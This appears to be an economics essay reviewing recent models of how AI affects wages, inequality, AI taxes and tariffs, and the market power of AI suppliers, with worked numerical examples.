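In the models so far, AI either takes over a task or leaves it alone. In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) add a third possibility they call simplification, where a person still does the task but needs less skill to do it.

The model gives each worker five skills (manual, math, social, technical and verbal) and each task a required level of each skill on a scale from 1 to 7. Its estimates use the jobs and wages of Americans in a survey that began in 1979, from when they were 25 until 2022. A worker who falls one step short in one skill is 4.3 percent less productive at the task. The penalty grows with the square of the gap, so a two-step gap reduces productivity by about 16 percent. If AI lowers the requirement by one step, the worker who was two steps short becomes about 14 percent more productive, and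 a fully qualified worker gains nothing.

Althoff and Reichardt had several language models rate what AI can do in 19,530 O*NET tasks under scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, AI saves workers 25 percent of their time on average and can do 22 percent of tasks alone. The most common change in a skill requirement is a one-step fall.

Workers then choose among occupations, learn on the job and bid down pay in occupations that have become easier to enter, until all markets clear. In the moderate scenario, the average wage rises by 28 percent and the 90-10 wage ratio (pay at the 90th percentile divided by pay at the 10th) falls by 24 percent. The ratio falls by 13 percent with slow progress and by 33 percent with rapid progress.

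Almost all of the fall in inequality comes from simplification, without which inequality would rise slightly. Speeding up human work adds 22 percent to average wages and automation adds 8 percent, while simplification subtracts 3 percent. Simplification lowers wages because people learn by doing tasks that are slightly too hard for them, and they learn less from easier tasks. Verbal skills lose the most value, while manual and math skills keep their value best.

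The most convincing support comes from job advertisements. Occupations rated as easier to simplify showed no distinct trend before 2022. Since then, employers have asked for less specialized expertise in them, and by early 2026 the gap had reached 0.4 standard deviations. This evidence concerns simplification, which drives the result on inequality.

The 28 percent is less certain, because the 8 percent from automation depends on AI doing its tasks for 27 percent less than people would, however much firms use it. Althoff and Reichardt take the 27 percent from an earlier estimate by Acemoglu. If capital were fixed, as in the 60 percent economy, the same saving would lower the average wage by about 1.4 percent for each percentage point of tasks automated.

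Adoption matters even more. The main results assume that everyone uses AI, but less-skilled workers have been slower to adopt it. When Althoff and Reichardt add a cost of adoption based on survey data, the 90-10 ratio still falls by 15 percent, but the average wage rises by only 0.3 percent. So nearly all of the gain in the average wage depends on whether the workers who would benefit most adopt AI.

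### Lower barriers to entering an occupation

Simplification changes who can apply for a job. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) study this effect in isolation in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*. With AI guidance, nurse practitioners may be able to make diagnoses that used to require a doctor, and paralegals to prepare documents that used to require a lawyer. Doctors' pay then faces downward pressure because more people can provide medical care, even though demand for it hasn't fallen.

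In the model, an occupation's wage depends on how productive its workers are and how scarce they are. Suppose customers' demand for the occupation's work has an elasticity of 2. If AI makes each worker 20 percent more productive and also brings in 20 percent more workers, the wage doesn't change, because the two effects cancel. With an elasticity of 3, the wage rises by about 6 percent.

Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate both effects for 923 occupations. Productivity gains rise almost steadily with the expertise an occupation requires. The number of newly qualified people also rises at first, but it drops sharply at the top because few workers are close to the threshold for the most demanding jobs. The most expert occupations therefore become more productive without facing much new competition. In the upper middle, competition from newcomers reduces the gains. In the least expert occupations,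 AI has little direct effect, but pay rises as some workers leave for better jobs.

On balance, the productivity effect is larger, so inequality between occupations increases. This contradicts Althoff and Reichardt, even though both papers treat lower skill requirements as equalizing. The results differ partly because Hosseini and Lichtinger compare average pay across occupations, whereas Althoff and Reichardt also count narrower pay gaps within occupations. The rest of the difference depends on how strongly productivity differences affect relative pay. Althoff and Reichardt use an elasticity of 1.57 between occupations, and note that when this elasticity is close to 1, higher productivity in one occupation barely changes its relative wage.

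In a second version of their model, Hosseini and Lichtinger leave out productivity and let workers in any occupation retrain for any other. Moving from nursing to medicine takes less retraining than moving from nursing to law, and AI reduces the retraining needed for some moves more than for others. In this version, lower retraining barriers alone reduce inequality between occupations by about 9 percent in the long run, and 80 percent of the reduction happens within nine years.

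How easily people change occupation also determines how much a shock to one occupation affects its pay. In the simplest version of the model in Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, if AI lowers an occupation's costs by 1 percent relative to another's, its relative wage falls by

$$\frac{\sigma - \psi}{\sigma + \kappa - 1}\ \text{percent}$$

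Here σ measures how easily AI replaces people within the occupation, ψ how strongly customers respond to lower prices, and κ how readily workers move. With σ at 2, ψ at 1.5 and κ at 2, a 10 percent fall in costs lowers the relative wage by 1.7 percent. If workers can't move, κ is 1 and the relative wage falls by 2.5 percent. If ψ is larger than σ, the relative wage rises.

Carpena and Galle estimate that language models raise real pay in every occupation, with the smallest gains for scientific technicians and administrative workers, and slightly reduce the return to education. Total real income grows by 8.7 percent in the fullest version of their model, and half of that growth comes from more people working and longer hours.

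### Tariffs and a tax on AI

A government that wants people to keep doing skilled tasks could tax imports or AI. *Tariffs, taxes and wages in the age of artificial intelligence* (*Economic Inquiry*, 2026) considers both taxes in an open economy with three industries. One industry makes its product from a continuum of tasks, each of which skilled workers or AI can do. Producing AI takes skilled labor and capital, so progress in AI reduces demand for skilled workers in some tasks but adds some demand for them in making AI.

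The reference economy shows why the two policies can work against each other. If a small country imports services, a 10 percent tariff on them raises the skilled wage by about 15 percent. If skilled labor makes up half the cost of producing AI and the other half stays the same, the price of AI rises by only about 7.5 percent. AI then becomes the cheaper option for more tasks, so the tariff raises skilled pay but shrinks the range of work that skilled people do.

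A tax on AI keeps tasks in human hands only if it is large enough to make AI as expensive as people. In one example, the whole world has AI that does half of every skilled job at half the cost, and skilled pay is 1.33. A worldwide 25 percent tax on AI protects no tasks because AI is still cheaper, but it reduces the savings from using AI and so lowers skilled pay to 1.17. At 50 percent, skilled pay reaches its lowest point, 1.00. Above that rate, firms start giving tasks back to people, but skilled pay doesn't return to 1.33 until the tax reaches 100 percent, and by then unskilled pay has dropped from 1.00 to 0.75.

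In a small open economy that buys AI at a world price, no tax on AI raises skilled pay. In the same example, skilled pay starts at 1.89, falls to 1.41 as the tax increases, and stays there. Skilled workers bear the whole tax because world markets set the prices of services and garments, and the foreign sellers of AI earn no rents in this example, so they can't absorb any of it.

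## Letting the supply of AI grow

The reference economy gains 50 AI workers, and wages adjust. A country's land is fixed and its number of workers is roughly fixed, but companies manufacture AI, and they make more whenever it earns more than it costs. *Our latest work*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. An analyst looking more than a few years ahead therefore has to assume a cost for AI rather than a quantity.

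### From a quantity of AI to a cost

A skilled worker in the reference economy earns 1.41 baskets. Suppose anyone can build and run an AI worker for 1.20 baskets. Companies add AI workers until skilled pay drops to 1.20, which takes about 19 of them. If the cost falls to 1.00, they continue until there are 50, the number assumed earlier. The skilled wage now equals the cost of an AI worker, however many skilled people there are. If ten more graduates joined the workforce, companies would build ten fewer AI workers and nobody's pay would change. With a fixed stock of 50 AI workers, the same ten graduates would have lowered skilled pay by about 5 percent.

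Part of the cost of AI is the cost of building and running data centers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Spread over five years without interest, that is about $8.5 billion a year, or roughly $1 for every kilowatt-hour the center uses at full power. AI that needed ten kilowatts to do one person's work would cost about $10 an hour, and pay for that work couldn't stay far above $10 an hour for long.

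### Why new technology cannot lower every wage

In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) proved a theorem about economies in which people can produce everything except labor. Its main assumptions are that doubling all inputs doubles output, that competition keeps prices equal to costs, and that the interest rate stays constant, so savers supply as much capital as firms want at the same return. The theorem compares an economy before a new technology arrives with the same economy after it has fully adjusted to the technology.

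The proof is short when there is one good and one kind of labor. Firms spend their revenue on materials, machines and wages, and competition leaves no profit, so total wages are

$$wL = F(L, X, K, \theta) - X - (i+\delta)K$$

Here F is output, L is labor, X is materials, K is machines, θ is the state of technology, i is the interest rate and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. Better technology raises output from the same inputs. Materials and machines cost no more than before, so the whole gain goes to workers. Firms also buy more machines, but the last machine they buy costs exactly what it adds to output, so the extra machines do not reduce workers' pay.

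With many goods and many kinds of worker, the proof starts from the good whose price rises most. Suppose it is furniture, up 10 percent. Furniture makers pay for labor, wood and machines. The price of wood and the rent on machines rose by 10 percent or less, because no price rose more than furniture's, and a constant interest rate makes the rent on a machine move with its price. Better technology can only have reduced costs. So the cost of furniture could rise by 10 percent only if at least one kind of furniture worker got a raise of 10 percent or more. That worker can now afford at least as much of everything.

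The argument resembles the proof that a price change always benefits some factor of production. In that proof, the one who gains could be a landowner, but in Caselli and Manning's economy it has to be a worker, because labor is the only input whose supply can't grow.

Even with one guaranteed winner, most workers could still lose. Caselli and Manning also showed that the average real wage rises if machines and other investment goods don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. New technology benefits either workers or the owners of capital. If machines get cheaper, the owners' existing machines lose value, so the gain must go to workers. The reference economy fits this result. As the cost of an AI worker falls from 1.41 to 1.20 to 1.00 baskets, total human pay rises from 141.4 to 143.3 to 150, although skilled workers lose at every step.

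The condition usually holds, since investment goods have been getting cheaper for decades. When it fails, the average wage can fall, as in this example based on Caselli and Manning's. Shoe workers and machine builders can't do each other's jobs. A new technique raises the share of shoemaking costs that goes to machines from one-third to two-thirds, and shoe output rises by 20 percent. The machine builders' methods haven't changed, so they can't build more machines, and the price of a machine rises 2.4 times. Builders' pay rises by 140 percent, shoe workers' pay falls by 40 percent, and the average wage falls by 14 percent. (The figures assume that interest and wear each cost 5 percent a year, and that half of the builders' own costs go to machines.)

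If people can move freely between occupations, every worker gains. Jobs that need long training or are unpleasant still pay more, but the gaps between wages stay the same, so all wages rise or fall together, and the theorem rules out a fall. If people can't move freely, a government can tax the workers who gain and pay those who lose. Caselli and Manning point out that this doesn't require a tax on robots.

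### Where the gain can go instead

In the economy where people do 60 percent of tasks, automating one more percentage point at half the cost lowered the average wage by 1.0 percent because the amount of capital was fixed. With *n* for labor's share of tasks, *r* for how many times cheaper AI is, Δ*a* for the share of tasks it takes over and *R* for the return on capital, the zero-profit condition gives

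$$\Delta \ln w \approx \frac{\Delta a \ln r - (1-n)\,\Delta \ln R}{n}$$

If savers supply more capital at an unchanged return, the last term is zero and the average wage rises by 0.69/0.6, or about 1.2 percent. This requires about 5 percent more capital. If the return rises by 1.7 percent, the average wage doesn't change. If it rises by 3.2 percent, as it does when capital is fixed, the average wage falls by 1.0 percent.

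Caselli and Manning see no clear reason for new technology to change the interest rate, because they compare economies that have stopped growing. Fast growth would raise the rate, because people who expect to be much richer soon want a high return before they will save. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulate an economy that grows by 18 percent a year once AI can do every task. Its return on capital, after depreciation, is 40 percent a year, compared with the 4 percent that savers in the model require when the economy isn't growing. The theorem is therefore less reliable for rapid automation, which worries people most, than for gradual change.

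Firms with market power can also keep the gain, but only if their profit margins grow. If firms in the 60 percent economy used the new technology to raise their prices by 2 percent relative to their costs, the 1.2 percent wage gain would become a loss of about 2.2 percent.

Scarce land or energy matters less at first. If landowners receive 10 percent of income and the amount of land is fixed while other capital can still grow, automating one point at half the cost raises the average wage by about 0.75 percent instead of 1.2 percent. Workers then gain only if AI is at least 1.18 times cheaper than people. But the effect builds up over time. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource with a 10 percent share to their most gradual scenario, wages stop rising after about ten years. In an EA Forum post, the economist Philip Trammell says he thinks that because natural resources earn a small share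 of income today, constant returns are a fair approximation as long as the economy doesn't move too far from its current state.

Trammell's more surprising example has no scarce resource. Capital can either run driverless factories or equip people, and only the driverless factories improve. Owners then move capital from workers to the driverless factories, where it earns more. If labor and capital have equal shares in the human sector, each doubling of the driverless factories' productivity halves the wage. This doesn't contradict Caselli and Manning, because the return on capital also doubles each time.

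The same thing happens if robots are perfect substitutes for people. Suppose each worker uses $100,000 of equipment, equipment earns a third of income, and a robot that can do any job costs $25,000. In a model by Trammell, firms then give each worker, human or robot, equipment worth half the price of a robot, or $12,500. The wage is proportional to the cube root of equipment per worker, so it falls by half, while the return on capital quadruples. Firms in this example buy robots only if they cost less than $200,000, and any robot they buy lowers wages. Only an improvement that also makes people more productive, such as better general technology, would raise wages again.

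### The race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh model the period that Caselli and Manning leave out, when automation and saving are both under way. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and AI takes over harder tasks each year. The tasks are complements, so no amount of one makes up for a lack of another.

People earn more than machines only while the tasks that AI can't do are short of workers. In the model, this holds while the ratio of capital to labor exceeds the ratio of automated tasks to human ones. The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labor. If no further saving added to that capital, people would lose their pay advantage once AI could do 82 percent of tasks. So many people would crowd into the remaining 18 percent that some would have to do automated tasks for the same pay as machines.

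| Scenario | What AI takes over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | Rise with output, about 2 percent a year |
| Full automation in 20 years | Every task | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Full automation in 5 years | Every task | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a slow trickle | Collapse, then start rising again after about 9 years |

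The outcome depends crucially on whether human work has a hardest task. If it does, AI eventually reaches it, and wages collapse however much people save. Wages can still rise a lot before then. If savers kept the return on capital at 14 percent before depreciation, the model's wage would be about 2.8 times its starting level when AI did 80 percent of tasks and about nine times when it did 90 percent, but only a third of its starting level at 100 percent. So rising wages during automation are not evidence that full automation would be harmless.

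If there is always some harder task left for people to do, what happens to wages depends on how fast AI automates tasks. With the simulations' settings, capital can grow by at most 18 percent a year in the long run, and wages collapse if AI takes over more than 18 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Below that limit wages grow, and they grow fastest when automation runs at 9 percent a year. A government that cared only about wages would therefore hold automation at 9 percent. In the 20-year scenario this means slowing AI down from about year 14, and the country eventually gives up nearly all the output it could have had.

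Trammell disputes the low level at which wages settle after full automation in Korinek and Suh's model. Korinek and Suh fit the model to today's economy and then make capital a perfect substitute for labor. Trammell argues that other, equally reasonable ways of making that change can produce any wage. In his robot example, the wage depends on what a robot costs, which can't be determined from today's data. If he is right, wages could still collapse, but the figure of one-third is arbitrary. Korinek and Suh also find that wages recover if AI automates research, because better technology raises the return on both labor and machines.

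Faster saving may not help workers as much as the race suggests. Acemoglu's *Capital and Wages* (2024) shows that more capital always raises wages if technology stays the same. But plentiful capital also encourages companies to develop more automation, and if they respond strongly enough, wages fall. In his growth model, a higher saving rate lowers wages at first and can slow their growth permanently.

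### AI that people build

Engineers, researchers and data workers build AI, and the companies that employ them have to outbid other employers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, by Matthew Jackson and Zafer Kanik, models this competition by dividing workers into three groups. AI can replace some, such as customer service staff. Others, such as software architects, can either build AI or work elsewhere. The rest, such as nurses, neither build AI nor are replaced by it.

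Suppose the groups are the same size and equally important in making final goods, and that replaceable workers and AI builders contribute equally to making AI. Before AI, everyone earns the same. Companies start buying AI once it is productive enough to compete with replaceable workers. By the time AI is 73 percent more productive than that, it has taken over all the replaceable work in final goods, and the replaceable workers have all moved to the AI industry:

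| | Change in pay since companies began buying AI |
|---|---|
| Replaceable workers | −45% |
| AI builders | +65% |
| Everyone else | +10% |

After that, all three groups' pay rises at the same rate. But AI's productivity has to rise another sixfold before replaceable workers earn what they did at the start, so their wages may recover too late to help someone who is 50 today.

In this model, retraining doesn't narrow the pay gap between builders and replaceable workers. While AI is taking over, the ratio of their pay depends only on AI's productivity and the mix of workers needed to make it. If a government retrains replaceable workers as builders, AI becomes cheaper to make, companies produce more of it, and the ratio returns to where it was. The people who retrain still gain, because they move to the better-paid group.

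The model contains no machines or buildings, so all of AI's cost is labor. Actual AI needs a lot of equipment, as the $38 billion data center shows. The builders' 65 percent is therefore probably too high, and much of the money would go to the owners of chips and buildings.

### The ceiling that AI's cost puts on pay

If AI can do a job, nobody will pay a person much more than AI would cost. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do all work and computing power grows without limit. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, without which growth would stop, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which can stay the same size while everything else grows. Companies eventually automate all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside AI. Each worker's pay then tends toward the value of the computing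 power needed to replace them. Supplementary work left to people pays less than that, since otherwise companies would automate it.

That value doesn't have to be low, because computing power always has other uses. Suppose AI needs an hour on a chip to draft a contract and another hour to produce a bag of groceries. A lawyer who drafts a contract saves an hour of chip time, so the contract is worth one bag. If AI becomes twice as efficient at both, the lawyer still earns one bag per contract. If it becomes twice as efficient only at contracts, the lawyer earns half a bag. The ceiling falls when AI improves faster at your work than at making the things you buy.

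So far, AI has improved much faster at desk work than at growing food or building houses. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test, 24.5-fold on another, and between 10-fold and 1,000-fold across a wider set of benchmarks. Suppose AI can do the work of someone who earns $30 an hour, but costs 100 times as much. If its cost falls 24.5-fold a year, it becomes cheaper than the worker in about 17 months, and a year later the ceiling on that person's pay is $1.22 an hour. If its cost falls 3.23-fold a year, it takes about four years to become cheaper, and a year later the ceiling is $9.29.

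Few people would keep doing the job for $1.22. Most would move to work that AI does less cheaply, and that work would determine their pay. The ceiling applies to pay for a task, and it limits a person's pay only once AI can cheaply do everything that person can do. Restrepo finds that pay drops suddenly at that point if a lack of AI capabilities had been holding back automation. If a shortage of computing power had been holding it back, pay changes gradually and total pay rises throughout.

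*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends the model to physical work, such as walking over rough ground or handling objects, which is easy for people but can take a lot of computing. If it takes enough, people keep this work for a long time and labor keeps a share of income. The note estimates the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² operations per second. Restrepo uses estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain, so all of today's AI chips together match between 10,000 and a million brains. Capacity would have to grow at least 8,000-fold to match eight billion people, and labor's share of income could then be at most half. At 100 times the computing power of all human brains, it could be at most 1 percent. Brain comparisons are crude, and AI already does many desk jobs with far less computing than a brain uses, so these figures are a better guide to the last jobs to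 be automated than to the next ones.

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn more than they did before AI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI and earn their old pay there. The argument assumes that computing power and skill are the only scarce inputs. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their *Discussion* of his chapter, doubt that the argument applies to our economy, because he compares full automation with none and we already have a lot of it. This matters in the example of the $25,000 robot, where workers who left for a robot-free zone would need $100,000 of equipment each to earn their old pay, and renting it would now cost four times as much.

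Thompson and colleagues also question whether computing will keep getting cheaper as the components on chips approach the size of atoms. They cite a study of computer vision, which estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades at many tasks AI could already do, even if the cost of AI halved every year. But language model prices have fallen much faster than that, and a factory that installs cameras has costs that a firm renting a chatbot doesn't.

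### A smaller share of a larger income

The average wage is output per worker multiplied by labor's share of income, so wages can rise while that share shrinks. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that, with competition and constant returns, the labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. Automation raises wages when labor's share is above that level, because output grows by more than enough to offset the fall in the share, and lowers wages when it is below.

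They then use data from the United States and 11 other rich countries and conclude that in all 12, labor's share is above the level that would maximize wages. For the United States, they estimate that a 1 percent fall in the labor share (from 60 to 59.4 percent of income, for example) raises the average wage by 2.4 percent, and that the falling share accounted for about 16 percent of real wage growth from 1954 to 2019.

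The theorem is sound, but the estimate is unreliable. In the task formula with fixed capital, a gain that large would require AI to do the newly automated tasks almost 300 times more cheaply than people. The estimate also depends on the choice of units. Autor and Kausik measure capital in dollars per hour worked, which gives roughly 200 for the United States. Their equation uses the logarithm of that figure and holds general productivity constant while the labor share changes. If they had measured capital in hundreds of dollars, the figure would be about 2, and with the same elasticity a falling labor share would lower wages.

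They also warn that the result holds only when technology or investment causes the fall. If companies instead use market power to take a larger share, wages fall directly and nothing offsets the loss.

### Does comparative advantage guarantee good jobs?

Some economists are optimistic because of an older argument from trade theory. A country gains from making what it is relatively best at, even if another country is better at everything, and they expect people to keep working alongside AI for the same reason. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* argues that chips, energy and land will always be scarce, so companies will use AI where its advantage over people is greatest and leave the remaining work to them.

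Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or teach 10 lessons, while a person can write one report or teach one lesson. The AI gives up 10 reports for every lesson it teaches, while a person gives up only one. People should therefore teach, even though the AI teaches ten times as fast.

Comparative advantage determines who does which work, but not what the work pays. If there are too few human teachers, AI teaches some lessons too, and a lesson costs a tenth as much as an hour of AI. When AI rents for $300 an hour, a teacher earns $30 an hour. If companies build more systems and the rent falls to $30, the teacher earns $3. Comparative advantage is the same in both cases, and people have work in both. Reports and lessons cost a tenth as much in the second case, so a teacher can buy as many as before. But if the price of food hasn't changed, an hour's pay buys a tenth as much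 of it.

Restrepo adds that comparative advantage doesn't keep AI out of people's jobs. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one makes both goods and its costs set their relative price. If only people did some essential kind of work while AI's output of everything else kept growing, that work would hold back the whole economy, and companies would soon use AI for it too.

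In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the best-known version of the optimistic argument, the economics blogger Noah Smith says only that people could keep well-paid jobs however good AI becomes, if something limits the amount of AI and doesn't limit people. His main example is limits on data centers. This condition seems to hold for now, since Epoch AI notes that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. But companies are spending heavily to remove the limits on supply. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* puts investment in AI in the trillions of dollars.

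Some workers may not have even this protection. *Why I'm worried about job loss* argues that many routine office jobs survive because organizations change slowly and colleagues protect one another, not because people have a comparative advantage in them. It expects this friction to fade.

Smith himself worries that AI will take the land and energy that people need. Someone who can't sell their labor for much could still, in principle, grow food and live as people did before AI, which puts a floor under wages. But growing food takes land, and if a data center's owner will pay more for the field than the crop is worth, wages lose that floor.

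## Deciding who is paid for AI: owners, suppliers and countries

The 50 AI workers in the reference economy earn 50 baskets, which go to their owners, whereas immigrants would keep what they earn. An analyst has to work out separately who the owners are, and the answer can matter more to a country's income than anything in the wage calculation.

Part of the 50 baskets covers costs. If an AI worker earns 1.00 and costs 0.60 to build and run, the 0.60 pays for chips, electricity and staff. The other 0.40 is AI rent, which the owner keeps only as long as competitors can't undercut the price.

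### Buying AI from abroad

The simplest case is a small country that imports all its AI. In the first benchmark of Athey and Scott Morton, described earlier, industry A employs skilled and unskilled workers, and industry B also buys AI from a foreign supplier. Firms make no profit and sell at fixed world prices, so changes in input costs have to cancel out within each industry:

$$\theta_{AS}\,\hat w_S + \theta_{AU}\,\hat w_U = 0 \qquad\qquad \theta_{BS}\,\hat w_S + \theta_{BU}\,\hat w_U + \theta_{BX}\,\hat p_X = 0$$

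Hats stand for percentage changes and θ for cost shares, as before, and $p_X$ is the price of AI. The first equation means that the two wages always move in opposite directions. Using it to eliminate the unskilled wage from the second gives

$$\hat w_S = -\,\frac{\theta_{BX}}{\theta_{BU}\,(R_B - R_A)}\;\hat p_X$$

where R is an industry's skilled cost share divided by its unskilled cost share. If B is the more skill-intensive industry, cheaper AI raises the skilled wage and lowers the unskilled one. If B is the less skill-intensive industry, the reverse happens.

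Suppose A is the garment industry, which spends 25 percent of its costs on skilled workers and 75 percent on unskilled workers. B is services, which spends 60 percent on skilled workers, 20 percent on unskilled workers and 20 percent on AI. When AI gets 10 percent cheaper, skilled pay rises by about 4 percent and unskilled pay falls by about 1.3 percent. If garment makers bought the AI instead, unskilled workers would gain the 4 percent. Which group gains depends on the sector that buys the AI, as trade economists argued in the sector-bias dispute, because the formula has no term for whose work the AI does.

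The country as a whole gains either way. Because the AI's earnings go abroad, all of the country's income is wages, and total wages rise by exactly what the country saves on AI. A country that spends $100 million a year on AI gains about $10 million from a 10 percent price cut. Paying foreigners is therefore not by itself a reason to expect a loss. The danger is that the supplier will not lower its price as its costs fall.

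### Losing twice

In this benchmark, a group that loses when AI gets cheaper usually gains when the supplier raises the price again, much as a tariff helps workers who compete with imports. Athey and Scott Morton look for cases of "double harm", in which the same group loses both times. This can happen when cheaper AI changes which industry is more skill-intensive. One such change is enough for skilled workers to lose both times, but the industries have to switch places twice for unskilled workers to do so.

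They give an example with three ways of making a unit of good B:

| Method | Skilled labor | Unskilled labor | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Some AI | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Heavy AI | 0.15 | 0.45 | 3.50 |

A unit of good A takes 0.50 of skilled labor and 0.45 of unskilled labor. To calculate wages, suppose that the country has 50 skilled and 100 unskilled workers, that they all earn 1.00 before AI arrives, and that world prices stay fixed.

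| Price of AI | Unskilled wage | Skilled wage |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.333, so nobody buys it | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.300 | 0.992 | 1.023 |
| 0.286 | 0.989 | 1.033 |
| 0.285 | 0.995 | 1.031 |
| 0.280 | 1.039 | 1.016 |

As the price of AI drops below 0.333, firms switch to the method that needs few unskilled workers, and unskilled pay falls. At about 0.286, the heavy-AI method becomes profitable. It uses three unskilled workers for every skilled one, so further price cuts raise unskilled pay. At 0.285, unskilled workers still earn less than they did without AI, and they would earn even less if the supplier raised the price to 0.286.

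The case is possible, but rare and small in this example. Unskilled workers never lose more than 1.1 percent, and the range of prices in which a price rise hurts them a second time is less than half a percent wide. The last line of the table is more worrying. At a price of 0.280, AI has made unskilled workers 4 percent better off, but a price rise of only 2 percent leaves them worse off than they were before AI.

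An analyst can't calculate these wages with the formula above. The formula's divisor is zero when the two industries use the same mix of workers, and in the example the country stops making good A as soon as AI arrives.

In a second benchmark, good A is a local service that can't cross borders. When cheaper AI expands industry B, workers leave A, which raises A's price and the cost of living. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that both groups' real wages can fall, as when an oil boom makes everything else in a country expensive. That seems impossible in the model as they describe it. B sells at a fixed world price, so when its AI gets cheaper, at least one group must earn more. The same two groups produce A, so A's price can't rise by a larger percentage than the pay of the group that does best, and that group can buy more than before.

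### Usage fees, access fees and a single supplier

A whole country can lose in Athey and Scott Morton's main model, where the AI supplier has market power and charges two kinds of fee. Both industries now sell only at home. Industry A is competitive. In industry B, many firms sell slightly different services, and each charges more than its running costs because customers value variety. New firms enter until the markup just covers their fixed costs. Those costs are a license fee, F, which the government collects and returns to residents, and an access fee, φ, which goes to the AI supplier abroad. The supplier also charges a usage fee, $p_X$, for each unit of work.

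A firm that adopts AI uses it for everything its unskilled workers used to do, and those workers have to find work in industry A. A small change in the price of AI, up or down, doesn't bring their old jobs back.

With AI, the country's real income changes by the factor

$$\frac{W^{AI}}{W^{0}} = \left(\frac{m^{0}}{m^{AI}}\right)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{F}{F+\phi}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\sigma-1}}\left(\frac{Y^{AI}}{Y^{0}}\right)^{1+\frac{\alpha}{\sigma-1}}$$

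Here *m* is the cost of producing one more unit of B, α is the share of income people spend on B, σ is how easily customers switch between B's firms, and Y is national income measured in units of good A. The first term is the gain from cheaper production. The second is the loss of variety when the access fee keeps firms out. The third is the change in income, which is smaller the more money goes abroad.

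In Athey and Scott Morton's model, the country sells nothing abroad, so it can't earn the money it pays the foreign supplier. A numerical example therefore needs an assumption they don't make. Suppose the supplier spends its fees on the country's in-person services (industry A). Industry B is office services. The country has 50 skilled workers, who earn 2.00 each, and 100 unskilled workers, who earn 1.00 each. People spend half their income on each industry, σ is 5, and the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of worker in A is 2. Without AI, a unit of office services costs 0.50 in skilled labor and 0.50 in unskilled labor.

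The supplier can charge at most 0.44 for doing the unskilled half, not 0.50. Once every firm has adopted AI, displaced workers crowd into in-person services and their wage drops, so a firm that went back to employing people would pay only 0.44. The adoption frontier is Athey and Scott Morton's term for the highest pairs of fees that firms will accept.

| | Skilled real pay | Unskilled real pay | National real income | Fees as a share of national income |
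|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap AI: usage fee 0.10 | +52% | −7% | +23% | 5% |
| Supplier sets the usage fee: 0.44 | +16% | −13% | +1% | 17% |
| Supplier sets both fees: usage 0.38, access a quarter of the license fee | +17% | −14% | −1% | 18% |
| Government caps the usage fee at 0.10, supplier sets the access fee | +24% | −20% | −6% | 13% |

All changes are relative to the same country without AI. Cheap AI makes the country much richer, but unskilled workers lose. A monopoly supplier takes nearly all of that gain and doubles the unskilled workers' loss. Compared with cheap AI, their money wage is higher, but the cost of living rises by twice as much. This double harm is large enough to matter, and it doesn't require the industries to trade places.

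With both fees, the country ends up slightly poorer than if AI had never come. Cheaper production adds 1.6 percent to real income and the change in money income adds 0.2 percent, but the loss of variety subtracts 2.8 percent. No firm has a reason to refuse AI, because each compares only its own costs with and without it and ignores the effect on displaced workers' pay and the money leaving the country.

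The last row illustrates Athey and Scott Morton's main advice to regulators, which is to control both fees, because the supplier will otherwise shift its charges to the uncontrolled one. When the government caps only the usage fee, the supplier raises the access fee to about three times the license fee. Three-quarters of the firms disappear, and the country is worse off than with no regulation. The size of that loss depends on how much customers value variety, which nobody has measured for services built on AI.

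The results are also sensitive to the elasticity in the industry that takes in the displaced workers. If it were 1 instead of 2, unskilled workers would lose far more from cheap AI, about 28 percent, but a monopoly price would then help them very slightly, so the double harm would disappear. Whether cheap or expensive AI hurts a group of workers therefore depends on what other work they can do. Athey and Scott Morton suggest that governments make those other jobs more productive, for example by hiring more teachers, nurses and carers and giving them AI tools.

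In much of the world, displaced workers would end up in informal work, such as street stalls and odd jobs. Informal work makes up about half of employment in Latin America. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* finds that cheaper AI there pushes people out of formal jobs if it easily replaces formal workers, and creates formal jobs if it doesn't.

How much market power AI suppliers will have is uncertain. Athey and Scott Morton point to Nvidia's dominance in advanced chips, the small number of companies that train the leading models, and the phone and office software through which most people use them. A bottleneck at any one of these points is enough to keep prices high, though open models that anyone can run might hold prices down. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, warns that a handful of providers could become toll roads across the economy.

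### A rich North and a poor South

For the world as a whole, no payments for AI go abroad, but they can still be concentrated in a few countries. In the North-South model described earlier, wages in the two regions converge as AI replaces skilled labor, but the gap in incomes widens under the assumption that the North owns 80 percent of AI and the South 20 percent.

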